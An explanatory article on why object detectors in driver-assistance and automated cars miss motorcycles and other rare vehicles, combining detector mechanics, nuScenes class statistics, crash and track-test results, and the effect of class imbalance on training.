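# Why learned object detectors miss rare and unusual vehicles

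## What is an object detector, and when is a vehicle class rare?

An object detector is a trained program that takes in a camera image or a laser scan and returns a list of the objects in it. Each entry has a box around the object, a class name such as "car" or "motorcycle", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Driver-assistance systems and self-driving cars use these lists to work out what is around them and when to brake. Detectors learn from recordings of traffic in which people have drawn and labeled the boxes, and most of the vehicles in those recordings are cars. Motorcycles, bicycles, excavators and ambulances are much rarer, and detectors tend to find them less reliably.

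How far the first fact explains the second depends on how the detector turns pixels into a list of objects, and on what "rare" means.

### From a street image to a list of objects

A car's front camera captures a few cars, a parked truck, and a motorcycle with its rider some way ahead. The detector in this example is YOLO26, a recent member of a widely used family of fast detectors (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026, *Ultralytics YOLO26*). The network turns the image into three grids of numbers, a fine one for small objects and two coarser ones for larger objects. Each grid cell is a candidate location, and an image of the usual 640 by 640 pixels has 8,400 of them (80² + 40² + 20²). For each candidate, the network outputs four numbers that define a box and one score per class. A candidate on the motorcycle might score 0.71 for "motorcycle", 0.22 for "bicycle" and almost zero for "truck".

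Most candidates lie on road, sky or wall and get low scores for everything. A confidence threshold removes them: the program throws away any candidate whose best score falls below it. Where to put the threshold is a matter of purpose. In an older detector, RetinaNet, Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, set it at 0.05, which makes sense for a benchmark that wants a long ranked list. A car that brakes for everything above 0.05 would be undriveable. *Generalization vs. Specialization* (2025), a comparison of image-segmentation models, shows a common way to pick a stricter value: try many thresholds on a set of validation images, keep the one with the best balance of misses and false alarms, then freeze it. (If a single threshold serves all classes and the balance pools all objects, the cars will largely settle where it ends up.)

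Several neighbouring candidates usually land on the same motorcycle, so the program has to remove near-copies by measuring how much their boxes overlap. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of equal height are each 100 pixels wide and one is shifted sideways by 20 pixels, they share 80 pixels of width out of 120, so their IoU is 0.67. Non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the others that overlap it by more than a set IoU (0.5 in RetinaNet), and repeats with the next-highest remaining box. It can delete a correct box when two motorcycles ride abreast and one's box mostly covers the other's. YOLO26 can run with this step, but by default it uses a second set of outputs, trained to give one box per object, and returns at most 300 boxes per image.

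A detector misses a real object when its final list has no box for that object. It can miss a motorcycle, for example, because no candidate box for it scored well, because the score fell just short of the threshold, or because the program removed its box as a duplicate. If the list has a box there but labels it "bicycle", the error is a misnaming. A false alarm is a reported object that does not exist.

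### Learning from labelled boxes

During training, the network processes labelled images, and a formula called the loss turns the difference between its outputs and the labels into a single number. The training program then adjusts the network's internal weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats the process many times.

Before computing the loss, the program determines which candidates should have detected which object. In YOLO26, at most ten candidates per labelled object count as positives. The rest count as background, with a target score of zero for every class. An image with five labelled objects therefore has at most 50 positives among 8,400 candidates, or 0.6%. RetinaNet has about 100,000 candidate boxes per image. A candidate takes an object's label if their IoU is at least 0.5 and counts as background if it is below 0.4. Training ignores the candidates in between. In both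 detectors, nearly all the candidates used in training are background.

Easy background candidates can dominate the standard loss because there are so many of them. A positive candidate with score p for the right class contributes −log(p), and a background candidate with score p contributes −log(1 − p). A background candidate that scores 0.01 therefore contributes only about 0.01, but 100,000 of them add up to about 1,000, while ten candidates on real objects that score only 0.1 add up to 23. Lin and colleagues identified this imbalance as the main reason why detectors that score all candidates in a single pass had been less accurate than slower designs, and they built a loss that shrinks the easy contributions. This imbalance between objects and background is separate from imbalance among object classes, such as many cars and few motorcycles, and a detector can have both.

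In earlier YOLO versions, some very small labelled objects contributed nothing to training, because a candidate was matched to an object only if the centre of the candidate's grid cell lay inside the labelled box. A distant motorcycle seen from behind may be five pixels wide, and the cells of the finest grid are eight pixels wide, so the box can fall between two centres and match no candidate. Jocher and colleagues fixed this in YOLO26 by enlarging very small boxes for the matching step only.

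### What a camera and a LiDAR supply

Many research vehicles also carry a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. The paper *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2020), which introduced one of the most widely used driving datasets, explains how cameras and LiDAR differ. Cameras record the edges, colour and lighting needed to tell a police car from a taxi, but it is hard to get distance from a flat image. LiDAR locates objects accurately in three dimensions but provides much less information about what they are.

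Camera images are much denser than LiDAR scans. The nuScenes vehicles have six cameras of 1,600 by 900 pixels, so one round of images has about 8.6 million pixels. Their LiDAR rotates 20 times per second and records up to 1.4 million points per second, so each rotation covers the whole surroundings with at most 70,000 points. Only a handful of these land on a small or distant object. Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion*, point out that even people struggle to find a pushchair in a LiDAR scan.

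The sensors also affect the labels. Each box in nuScenes is three-dimensional, with a position, size and heading. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the dataset's makers discarded boxes containing no LiDAR or radar points, since those objects were probably hidden or far away. A detector therefore never trains on those objects, and failing to report them does not count as a miss.

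### Scoring a detector on ten motorcycles

Say the test images contain ten real motorcycles, and the detector outputs eight boxes with that name. Ranked by confidence, their scores are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The fourth and the seventh are false alarms and the other six are correct. Recall is the share of the real motorcycles that the detector found. Precision is the share of the reported boxes that are correct. Both depend on the threshold:

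| Confidence threshold | Boxes reported | Correct | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 3 | 30% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 6 | 5 | 50% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 8 | 6 | 60% | 75% |

Average precision (AP) removes the need to choose a threshold. It is calculated by going down the ranked list, recording the precision at each real motorcycle, and averaging over all ten motorcycles, with zero for each one the detector never finds. Here that is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/3 + 4/5 + 5/6 + 6/8 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 10 = 0.54, usually written as 54. The four motorcycles the detector never finds cap the AP at 60, however well it ranks the rest. An AP of 54 also doesn't guarantee how the detector will perform in any particular car, which runs it at one threshold, possibly the one in the top row of the table.

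All this requires a rule for when a box counts as correct. Image benchmarks typically require a minimum IoU, often 0.5. For three-dimensional boxes seen from above, the same sideways error lowers the IoU more for narrow objects than for wide ones. Shifting the box of a car 1.9 metres wide sideways by 0.6 metres still leaves an IoU of 0.52, but the same shift reduces the IoU to zero for a bicycle 0.6 metres wide. Caesar and colleagues gave this as one reason for matching boxes by the distance between their centres instead. The nuScenes AP is an average over four maximum distances (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres), and it excludes the parts of the precision-recall curve where recall or precision is below 10%.

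A motorcycle labeled "bicycle" lowers the score twice, once as a missed motorcycle and once as a false bicycle. For braking, a box with the wrong name is much better than no box, but AP does not reflect this. Ma and colleagues therefore also report a version of AP that does not count confusions between related classes as false alarms.

mAP is the mean of AP over classes. If cars score 90 and motorcycles 54, the mAP is 72, even if there are forty times as many cars. Scarce classes therefore count as much as common ones, as long as they are among the classes in the average.

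### Counting boxes in nuScenes

The nuScenes dataset has 1,000 scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long and labeled twice a second. Annotators at Scale AI assigned each object to one of 23 classes. The counts below come from *NuScenes Dataset*, a data card that reproduces the table from the dataset's site. Scale AI's *nuScenes by Motional* lists the same figures for the more common vehicle classes. The "Bus" count combines rigid buses (14,501) and articulated buses (1,820), which the site lists separately.

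| Vehicle class | Labelled boxes | Cars per box of this class |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 493,322 | 1 |
| Truck | 88,519 | 5.6 |
| Trailer | 24,860 | 20 |
| Bus | 16,321 | 30 |
| Construction vehicle | 14,671 | 34 |
| Motorcycle | 12,617 | 39 |
| Bicycle | 11,859 | 42 |
| Ambulance | 49 | 10,068 |

These are counts of boxes, and the number of different vehicles is much smaller. An object that stays in view for a whole scene yields about 40 boxes, so two ambulances could account for all 49 ambulance boxes, and little more than 300 motorcycles could account for the 12,617 motorcycle boxes. About 70% of the two-wheeler boxes (bicycles, motorcycles and similar vehicles) have no rider, which is in line with the larger vehicles, about two thirds of which are parked.

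The counts also don't show how common each class is on the road, because Caesar and colleagues picked the scenes by hand, partly to include rare classes such as ambulances. Even after looking for ambulances, they had only 49 boxes. nuImages is a later companion set of 93,000 images. Fong and colleagues report that a selection program chose about three quarters of them for being difficult, with a particular focus on rare classes like bicycles.

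Class imbalance is usually summarized by the imbalance factor, which is the count of the most common class divided by the count of the rarest. Ma and colleagues give factors of 1,670 for the driving dataset nuScenes and 2,500 for another, Argoverse 2, compared with 500 and 1,000 for two standard image recognition datasets that are long-tailed, meaning that many of their classes each appear seldom. The nuScenes factor is much lower than the ratio in the table above, where cars outnumber ambulances by 10,000 to one. This seems to be mostly because Ma and colleagues use 18 classes instead of 23. *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Fusion* (Peri, 2023) lists those 18, with a single "emergency vehicle" class and no separate classes for ambulances and police cars. The rarest class is then personal mobility devices such as scooters, with 395 boxes, which would make the factor about 1,250.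 The remaining difference between 1,250 and 1,670 may come from counting only part of the recordings.

So the factor depends heavily on how the classes are divided, and it describes only the two ends of the range, which makes it a poor guide to classes in between, such as motorcycles. Ma and colleagues sort the classes into "many" (over 50,000 boxes), "medium" (5,000 to 50,000) and "few" (under 5,000). They put motorcycles and bicycles in the medium group, along with buses, trailers and construction vehicles. Motorcycles have 12,617 boxes, about one for every forty car boxes but about 250 times as many as ambulances, which have 49. An explanation of why detectors miss ambulances may therefore not apply to motorcycles.

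The official benchmark does not score the rarest classes. The supplement to *nuScenes* (2020) explains that the benchmark merges similar classes and drops those with fewer than 10,000 boxes, which leaves ten of the original 23. Bicycles narrowly met the threshold, but ambulances and police cars did not, so a detector could miss every one of them without lowering its mAP. *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (2023) criticized driving benchmarks in general for this practice and proposed scoring all classes. *Argoverse 2* (2023) has enough samples to evaluate 26 of its 30 classes.

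### Three things "rare" can mean

Everything so far concerns a class with few examples. The label exists, and one can count how often annotators used it.

A vehicle can also be an unusual member of a common class. In *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022) at the self-driving company Waymo used a dataset that gives large and small vehicles the same label, "vehicle", so class counts can't identify the unusual ones. Instead, they took the list of numbers x that a detector computes internally for each object it finds, fitted a probability model p to those lists, and defined rareness as −log p(x). An irregularly shaped truck gets a high value because few other objects produce similar numbers. One weakness is that a vehicle the detector never finds gets no value. Some classes also vary more than others. Fong and colleagues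 report that when the nuScenes makers checked for boxes of odd sizes, construction vehicles were the most irregular, so 14,671 boxes of them probably cover their class less well than the same number would cover buses.

Finally, the vehicle may not belong to any class the detector was trained to recognize. *CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) collects 5,937 hazardous and unfamiliar objects from 1,500 road scenes and separates new instances of common classes from instances of new classes, which make up over 90% of the collection. An ordinary detector should find an overturned truck, because "truck" is one of its classes, but it often fails. It has no correct label for an object outside its classes, and how training affects its response to such objects depends on how the dataset treats them.

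The sense in which a vehicle is rare depends on the dataset as much as on the vehicle. An ambulance belongs to a class with few examples under the 23 nuScenes labels, has no label in the ten-class nuScenes benchmark, and is an unusual member of a common class in a dataset where the only label for it is "vehicle".

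## How often do cars fail to react to motorcycles and unusual vehicles?

A benchmark score measures how well a detector finds objects in recorded images, but it doesn't show whether a car will brake in traffic. Braking also depends on the sensors that supply the detector with data, a tracker that follows each detected object over time, and rules that determine when to brake. Most new cars have two safety systems that combine these components. Forward collision warning alerts the driver to an imminent crash, and automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes if the driver does not react.

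Researchers evaluate these systems by counting crashes and by driving cars at dummy vehicles on test tracks. Both methods show that the systems work less well for motorcycles than for cars. They also work less well for trucks, even though trucks are bigger than cars.

### Rear-end crashes in 18 US states

The most useful crash figures come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In *Are front crash prevention systems less effective at preventing rear-end crashes*, Cicchino and Kidd (2023) collected police records of more than 160,000 rear-end crashes from 2017 to 2021. The striking cars were 2016 to 2020 models that either had both safety systems as standard or could not have them at all. The study excluded models on which the systems were optional.

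Each year, 371 of every 100,000 registered cars without the systems ran into the back of another passenger vehicle. The rate for cars with the systems was 141 per 100,000, or 62% lower. After adjusting for differences in age, make and type between the two groups, Cicchino and Kidd found a 53% reduction.

| Vehicle struck | Crashes by cars with the systems | Crashes by cars without | Adjusted reduction | 95% confidence interval |
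|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger vehicle | 37,380 | 120,038 | 53.4% | 52.6 to 54.2% |
| Motorcycle | 142 | 360 | 41.0% | 26.7 to 52.5% |
| Medium or heavy truck | 1,165 | 2,828 | 38.4% | 33.5 to 43.0% |

Of every 100 crashes expected without the systems, about 47 still happen when the vehicle in front is a car, 59 when it is a motorcycle and 62 when it is a truck. Cicchino and Kidd estimate that if the systems worked as well for motorcycles and trucks as they do for cars, they would prevent about 500 more of the roughly 5,000 motorcycle crashes in the United States each year, and 5,500 more of the 39,000 truck crashes.

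The motorcycle estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 142 crashes by equipped cars. The difference between motorcycles and cars is statistically significant (p = 0.03), but it could be much smaller or larger than 12 points. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the estimated reduction is larger for motorcycles (62%) than for cars (51%). That reversal probably means little, since equipped cars caused just 14 such motorcycle crashes and the difference is not significant. Still, nobody has shown a gap in these crashes, which matter most. Motorcycles are the struck vehicle in less than 1% of all rear-end crashes by passenger vehicles, but in about 11% of the fatal ones.

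The number of training examples may not fully explain the differences between vehicle types. The nuScenes dataset has seven times as many truck boxes as motorcycle boxes, yet trucks have the lowest reduction in the table. This is weak evidence, since carmakers train on their own data and the motorcycle interval is too wide to rank the two classes. Trucks also spend more time on interstate highways, where speeds are high and crash prevention works less well. Cicchino and Kidd could not separate this effect from trouble detecting trucks.

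### Driving at dummies

A test track removes most of these differences, because the same car can approach different vehicles at the same speed. *The effectiveness of forward collision warning systems* (Kidd, Anctil and Charlebois, 2024) reports a joint study by IIHS and Canada's transport department. The researchers drove five 2021 and 2022 models toward 19 stationary vehicles and dummies at 50, 60 and 70 km/h, and recorded whether and when the car gave a warning. They compared the results with those for a standard dummy that looks like the back of a passenger car.

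Five car models gave a warning in about nine of ten trials with the standard car dummy but only about seven of ten with two motorcycle dummies, according to IIHS's *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention* (2023). They warned in fewer than eight of ten trials with a school bus, a fire truck, a tractor-trailer and a separate box trailer. All five had IIHS's highest rating at the time, from a test that used only a car dummy and speeds of up to 40 km/h.

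Kidd says motorcycles are hard for cameras and radar to identify because they are narrow, while the dimensions of very large vehicles seem to cause errors in the algorithms. This is a reasonable guess, but the study recorded only the warnings, not the detectors' outputs.

Kidd and colleagues counted two targets as equivalent only if their shares of trials with a warning were within 20 percentage points of each other and their average warning timing was within 0.23 seconds. This standard is fairly demanding, and some dummies of the same kind of vehicle from different manufacturers did not meet it. A car's result with a motorcycle dummy therefore depends partly on the dummy, and the car could do better or worse with a real motorcycle.

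### Newer cars do much better

In 2024 IIHS introduced a harder test, with a car dummy, a motorcycle dummy and a real semitrailer, at 50, 60 and 70 km/h. Under the scoring in IIHS's *Front crash prevention*, a warning counts if it comes at least 2.1 seconds before the projected impact, and warnings make up a third of the maximum score. The rest depends on how much the car slows down by itself, averaged over three runs. The semitrailer counts only towards the warning score, because the driver steers away from it.

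Of the first ten small SUVs it tested, IIHS (2024) rated one good, two acceptable, three marginal and four poor. Even the one rated good, a Subaru Forester, hit the motorcycle dummy in tests at 70 km/h, after slowing by an average of 48 km/h. In tests at 50 km/h, the poorly rated Chevrolet Equinox slowed modestly for the car dummy and barely for the motorcycle dummy.

By February 2025, 22 of the latest 30 vehicles were rated good or acceptable for front crash prevention, according to IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025). Motorcycles were still the most common reason for a lower rating. In the 70 km/h test, every vehicle rated acceptable hit the motorcycle dummy, some at more than 40 km/h. In the 50 km/h test, every vehicle rated poor hit the dummy when it was in the middle of the lane.

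Ratings have continued to improve. IIHS (2026) reports that more than 70% of the 85 vehicles tested from model year 2025 were rated good or acceptable, as were more than 77% of the 2026 models tested by March. These percentages combine all three targets, so we can't tell from them how many cars reliably stop for motorcycles. IIHS now also requires at least an acceptable rating for its top award, which gives carmakers a reason to work on these scenarios.

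Some models have improved quickly. The Mazda CX-5's rating went from poor in 2025 to good after a redesign for 2026, according to IIHS's *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards*. The 2023 figures come from cars built between 2016 and 2022, so they are a poor guide to a car bought today, though most cars on the road are not that new.

### A warning without braking

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has published more detailed results for four recent cars. *An Evaluation of Light-Vehicle Automatic Emergency Brake System Responses* (Forkenbrock, Zeits and colleagues, 2026) took its scenarios from the federal braking standard but replaced the standard's dummy car with dummy motorcycles and bicycles. Each car approached a dummy that was standing still, moving slowly, or braking to a stop ahead of it.

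All four cars gave a warning in every trial, but each made contact in at least one, and sometimes a car hardly braked. The Toyota Corolla avoided a stationary motorcycle in every trial up to 70 km/h, whereas the Tesla Model 3 began hitting it at 30 km/h. Bicycles weren't always harder to avoid, as the Corolla and the Subaru Crosstrek avoided every bicycle that was moving or braking.

Some of the failures are strange. In one scenario, the Corolla followed 40 metres behind a motorcycle at 50 km/h until the motorcycle braked hard. The Corolla avoided one manufacturer's dummy motorcycle in all ten trials but hit another manufacturer's in four of six, barely slowing before impact at 48 to 49 km/h. Both dummies mostly reflected radar within the limits of the relevant international standard, and Forkenbrock and colleagues could not explain the difference. The Crosstrek avoided a stationary motorcycle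 at every speed from 20 to 60 km/h, but at 10 km/h it hit one of the two dummies in all three trials when that dummy stood off-centre. The motorcycle's size or distance is unlikely to explain those collisions.

Since a warning came every time, something in each car had registered an obstacle. The detector could still have contributed to these failures. A car might warn after a weak detection but brake only after a more confident one, or warn from radar alone but brake only once the camera also detects the obstacle. Or the detection may have been fine and the rule for when to brake too strict. The published measurements don't show which of these happened.

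IIHS gives the 2024 Cadillac Lyriq its top rating, "good". At the three speeds IIHS uses, the Lyriq hit NHTSA's stationary motorcycles in two of 26 trials, at 26 and 29 km/h. A car with a top rating can therefore occasionally fail at something it usually does well. NHTSA included no car dummy in these trials, so they don't show whether the same vehicles would have done better with cars.

### Two motorcyclists in July 2022

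Two motorcyclists died in collisions with Teslas in the dark in July 2022. On 7 July, a Model Y and a Yamaha motorcycle collided before dawn on a freeway in Riverside, California. On 24 July, a Model 3 hit the back of a Harley-Davidson at night near Draper, Utah. The Utah driver told police that Autopilot, Tesla's system for steering and keeping distance under the driver's supervision, was on. In Riverside, police were still investigating a month later whether Autopilot had been on. NHTSA opened special investigations into both crashes (Kotoski, 2022, *Tesla Autopilot Kills Motorcyclist, Sparks Investigation*). *U.S. agency probes Tesla crashes that killed 2 motorcyclists* (CBS News, 2022) reports that the head of a safety group said Autopilot was failing to recognize motorcyclists.

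The evidence weakens that explanation for the Utah crash. The district attorney's investigators found that the Tesla detected the motorcycle and began braking nearly a second before the driver, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Tesla and other ‘self-driving’ cars are changing Utah roads* (2024). The motorcyclist had crossed a double line into the Tesla's lane and was apparently slowing down. Prosecutors filed no charges, and the district attorney said the system had reacted sooner than a human could have. The motorcyclist's parents are suing Tesla and the driver.

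The district attorney compared the car with a driver who, according to the lawsuit, was too tired to drive normally. An attentive driver might have done better, especially if the motorcyclist signalled for several seconds before changing lanes, as is also alleged in the lawsuit. The most important fact about the detector is when it first found the motorcycle, but the public account doesn't include this. At the Tesla's reported speed of 75 to 80 mph, a car covers about 35 metres per second. If the detector had been one second late, the car would have had that much less distance to brake in, and it would still have braked before its driver.

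NHTSA's wider investigation of Autopilot ended in April 2024. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes, of which 211 involved a Tesla driving into something in its path. The published analysis does not identify either of the July 2022 crashes or count motorcycle crashes separately. Investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes. In 59 of them, it was visible for at least five seconds, which would usually have given an attentive driver time to react.

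The defect NHTSA identified was therefore that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) describes the resulting recall of about two million cars, which improved the warnings to drivers. NHTSA then opened another inquiry into whether this remedy works. NHTSA also mentions situations in which Autopilot can't detect or respond to objects, so its detector wasn't necessarily good, but in a driver-assistance system the driver is supposed to make up for those limits.

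A motorcyclist near Seattle died in April 2024 after a Tesla using "Full Self-Driving" software hit him from behind. Fortune (2024) reported that the driver admitted being distracted by a phone and recalled a bang as the car lurched forward. The driver's distraction doesn't explain why the car didn't stop.

### When the wrong name or the wrong path matters

The best-documented case of a detector contributing to a death is the March 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, used the car's internal data to reconstruct the crash in its 2019 report.

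The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, which was enough time to stop. But its software kept changing her class between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the class changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore kept treating her as stationary or as travelling along a lane, although several seconds of tracking showed her crossing the road. It recognized that a crash was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, and a rule meant to prevent unnecessary emergency braking then delayed its response by another second.

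The car detected Herzberg many times but assigned her the wrong class, an error this report calls a misnaming. The error did harm because other parts of the software relied on the class. A different tracker could have kept her positions and predicted her path correctly despite the wrong class. Herzberg was an unusual sight for the software because she was a person with a bicycle and because she was crossing outside a crosswalk, which the NTSB found the design did not allow for.

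A driverless car can detect and classify an unusual vehicle correctly and still hit it. In December 2023 a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards, at an angle across two lanes. A few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. In its account of the software recall that followed, Waymo said the cars had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move because its direction didn't match the tow truck's. If this is right, training on more pictures of pickups would not have helped much, though more examples of badly towed ones might have. Unlike human drivers, the cars in a fleet all run the same software, so if one mishandles a strange vehicle, the next one probably will too.

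### Fewer injuries than with human drivers

Crash stories leave out the motorcycles and bicycles that cars passed safely. The best available figures come from a 2025 comparison by Waymo, covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver. The company's researchers found 82% fewer crashes with injured cyclists, and 82% fewer with injured motorcyclists, than they would expect from human drivers in the same cities.

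These large differences are strong evidence against the idea that automated cars in general can't detect two-wheelers. However, the researchers work for Waymo, and they had to estimate the human crash rate from police records, which miss some minor injuries. Crashes that injure motorcyclists are also so rare that the exact percentage is uncertain even after 56.7 million miles. Waymo's cars at that time drove in only a few cities and used LiDAR and radar as well as cameras, so the result doesn't apply to a family car with a single front camera.

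Waymo's figures are good evidence about the safety of its service but only indirect evidence about its detector. They compare Waymo's cars with human drivers, who are bad at noticing motorcycles, so a detector could be worse at finding motorcycles than cars and still be better than people at finding both. A car that drives slowly and leaves plenty of room can also have few crashes despite a mediocre detector, because it has more time to find an object it missed at first.

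### Cars also hit ordinary stopped cars

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system, hit stationary vehicles on highways in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people in total. One of the vehicles they hit was a Honda CR-V, a very common car. Skores's *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* reports that neither the driver nor the automation braked or tried to steer away in either crash. The NTSB found that overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes.

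In its March 31 report, NTSB (2026) listed problems including an alcohol-impaired driver, weak monitoring of drivers' attention, and shortcomings in how Ford implemented the system. Ford said the investigation found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. If so, a working system can drive into a stopped car without braking, and its failure to brake for a motorcycle would not by itself be evidence of a problem with motorcycles.

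Braking rules are one possible reason. A car that brakes hard for something that isn't there can cause a crash behind it. In 2022, NHTSA was investigating more than 750 complaints that Teslas braked for no reason, CBS News reported. Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring a higher confidence score or several consecutive detections before the car brakes. Both measures delay braking most for objects the detector is unsure about, so a modest weakness in detecting motorcycles can become a larger weakness in braking for them. The sensor might also supply too little information, or the tracker might lose an object the detector had found.

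Investigators can blame a crash on the vehicle ahead being a motorcycle only if they know the car would have braked for another car in the same place. Track tests with both targets have shown this for many models. To blame the detector in particular, investigators also need a record of what it output in the seconds before impact, which the NTSB had for the Tempe crash. The NTSB found that no federal rule requires cars with partial automation to record such data.

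## How does a shortage of training examples cause a miss?

Suppose a detector outputs no box for a motorcycle in clear view, and its training data had about forty cars for every motorcycle, roughly the ratio in nuScenes. That imbalance could have caused the miss in more than one way. The detector may recognise motorcycles but score them too low, which a small correction may fix. Or it may never have learned what motorcycles look like, and would then need more training examples of them.

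### Every car pushes the motorcycle score down

The loss is a sum over all the candidates used in training, so cars contribute about forty times as many terms as motorcycles, and background contributes even more. The training program reduces the loss by moving the network's weights against the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes.

For each candidate, the last layer of the network computes a raw number z for every class, and a formula turns z into a score p between 0 and 1. The standard loss is called cross-entropy. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Equalization Loss for Long-Tailed Object Recognition*, give its gradient:

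- ∂L/∂z = p − 1 for the candidate's true class
- ∂L/∂z = p for every other class

Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the true class's score up by 1 − p and every other class's score down by p, where p is the predicted probability of the class being pushed. The formula is the same whether the class scores must add up to 1 (softmax) or the detector scores each class independently (sigmoid), as RetinaNet does.

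During training, a candidate on a car that currently scores 0.90 for "car", 0.05 for "motorcycle" and 0.05 for "background" pushes the car score up by 0.10 and the motorcycle score down by 0.05. Forty such cars push the motorcycle score down by 2.0 in total. The one motorcycle that appears with them, if its motorcycle score is currently 0.30, pushes it up by only 0.70. A thousand patches of empty road, each with a motorcycle score of 0.001, push it down by another 1.0.

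As the motorcycle score falls, the downward push weakens and the upward push grows, so the score settles above zero. If the network couldn't tell motorcycles from cars, the two pushes would balance when 1 × (1 − p) = 40 × p, which gives p = 1/41, or 0.024, the share of motorcycles among the objects. When the network can't distinguish two classes, their scores settle at their relative frequencies, so the loss is working correctly when it suppresses a scarce class.

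Training on cars lowers the motorcycle score less when the network can tell the two apart. The change to a class's weights is the gradient times the candidate's features, which are the numbers that the lower layers have computed for it. A car therefore lowers the motorcycle score mainly for objects with car-like features. The score drops most for motorcycles that resemble something common, such as a distant one whose headlight could belong to a car.

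Tan and colleagues measured these pushes in a detector trained on LVIS, a set of everyday photographs labeled with more than 1,200 classes, hundreds of which appear in only a few images. (LVIS scores both object outlines and boxes, and the LVIS AP values below are for outlines unless marked "box AP".) On average, the gradient from a class's own examples was larger than the gradient from everything else for the frequent classes, but smaller for the rare ones. Switching off the push from other objects for the scarcer classes, while keeping the push from background, raised AP on the rare classes from 7.2 to 11.3 and hardly changed it on the frequent ones, so the suppression had been making the detector miss objects. *The Equalization Losses* (2022) reports a similar gradient imbalance in two other long-tailed datasets, ImageNet-LT and ADE20K-LT.

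The suppression also shows up in the trained network's weights. In the last layer, each class has its own list of weights, which are multiplied by the candidate's features and added to a constant to give the class's raw score. *Overcoming Classifier Imbalance for Long-tail Object Detection with Balanced Group Softmax* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares the size of these weights in two copies of the same detector. In the copy trained on COCO, a standard dataset in which most of the 80 classes have 1,000 to 10,000 examples, all classes had weights of similar size, between 0.75 and 1.25. In the copy trained on LVIS, classes with fewer examples had smaller weights, almost zero for the scarcest classes. A class with such small weights can hardly reach a high score, however well an object matches it.

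### A trained score includes the class frequency

Cross-entropy is lowest when each score equals the probability that the candidate belongs to the class, given its features and given how often the class occurred in training. Bayes' theorem splits this probability into two parts:

posterior odds = prior odds × evidence

The prior odds are the ratio of motorcycles to background patches among the training candidates. The evidence is how many times more likely these features are to appear on a motorcycle than on background. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds. Odds of a to b correspond to a score of a/(a + b).

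Here is an invented example with a car and a motorcycle that are equally easy to recognise:

| | Car | Motorcycle |
|---|---|---|
| Prior odds against background | 1 to 10 | 1 to 400 |
| Evidence from the image | 200 to 1 | 200 to 1 |
| Posterior odds | 20 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Score | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| Result with a threshold of 0.5 | Reported | Missed |

The car needs evidence of only 10 to 1 to reach the threshold, while the motorcycle needs 400 to 1.

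A score of 0.33 is accurate if the road resembles the training data, because one in three such candidates really is a motorcycle. Reporting all of them would produce two false alarms for every correct detection. This is the better choice if a miss is more than twice as bad as a false alarm, which seems likely for a warning but is less clear for hard braking. A threshold of 0.5 for every class treats the two errors as equally bad. The score becomes inaccurate when a car drives somewhere with many more motorcycles than its training data had.

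The prior also depends on how training selects candidates. Tan and colleagues trained their classifier on three background candidates for each candidate on an object, whereas over 99% of YOLO26's candidates are background. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues that the prior a network effectively learns can differ from the class counts, and estimates it from the network's outputs. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) points out that removing the prior also requires calibrated scores, meaning, for example, that one in three boxes with a score of 0.33 is correct.

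Removing the prior from a trained detector shows how much it matters. In *Fractal Calibration for long-tailed object detection*, Alexandridis, Elezi and colleagues (2024) took a detector trained on LVIS and subtracted the logarithm of each class's share of the labelled objects from that class's raw score. They did not change the background score or retrain the detector. AP on the rare classes rose from 8.2 to 16.5. The network already had evidence for many of these objects, but the low prior was keeping their scores down.

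In theory, the correction should use the natural logarithm, but a correction less than half as strong did just as well on the rare classes and better overall (26.3 against 25.1). This fits the argument that the learned prior differs from the raw counts. The problem remained with a stronger network, Swin-B, a transformer pretrained on a very large image collection. A version of the correction that also accounts for where in the image each class tends to appear raised its rare-class AP from 28.9 to 35.5, while AP on the frequent classes stayed at 38.7.

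AP probably understates the effect on a car, because AP depends on how the motorcycle scores rank against each other, and lowering them all together barely changes that ranking. A fixed threshold, however, removes every detection that scores below it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Classification Calibration for Long-tail Instance Segmentation*, tested a detector on LVIS with the usual threshold of 0.05 and then with none. Removing the threshold raised AP from 5.4 to 13.3 for classes with 10 to 99 labelled training objects, and from 25.1 to 27.0 for classes with at least 1,000. Scores on LVIS are unusually low because more than 1,200 classes share a total of 1, so a driving detector with ten classes would lose less at 0.05, but a car needs a much higher threshold.

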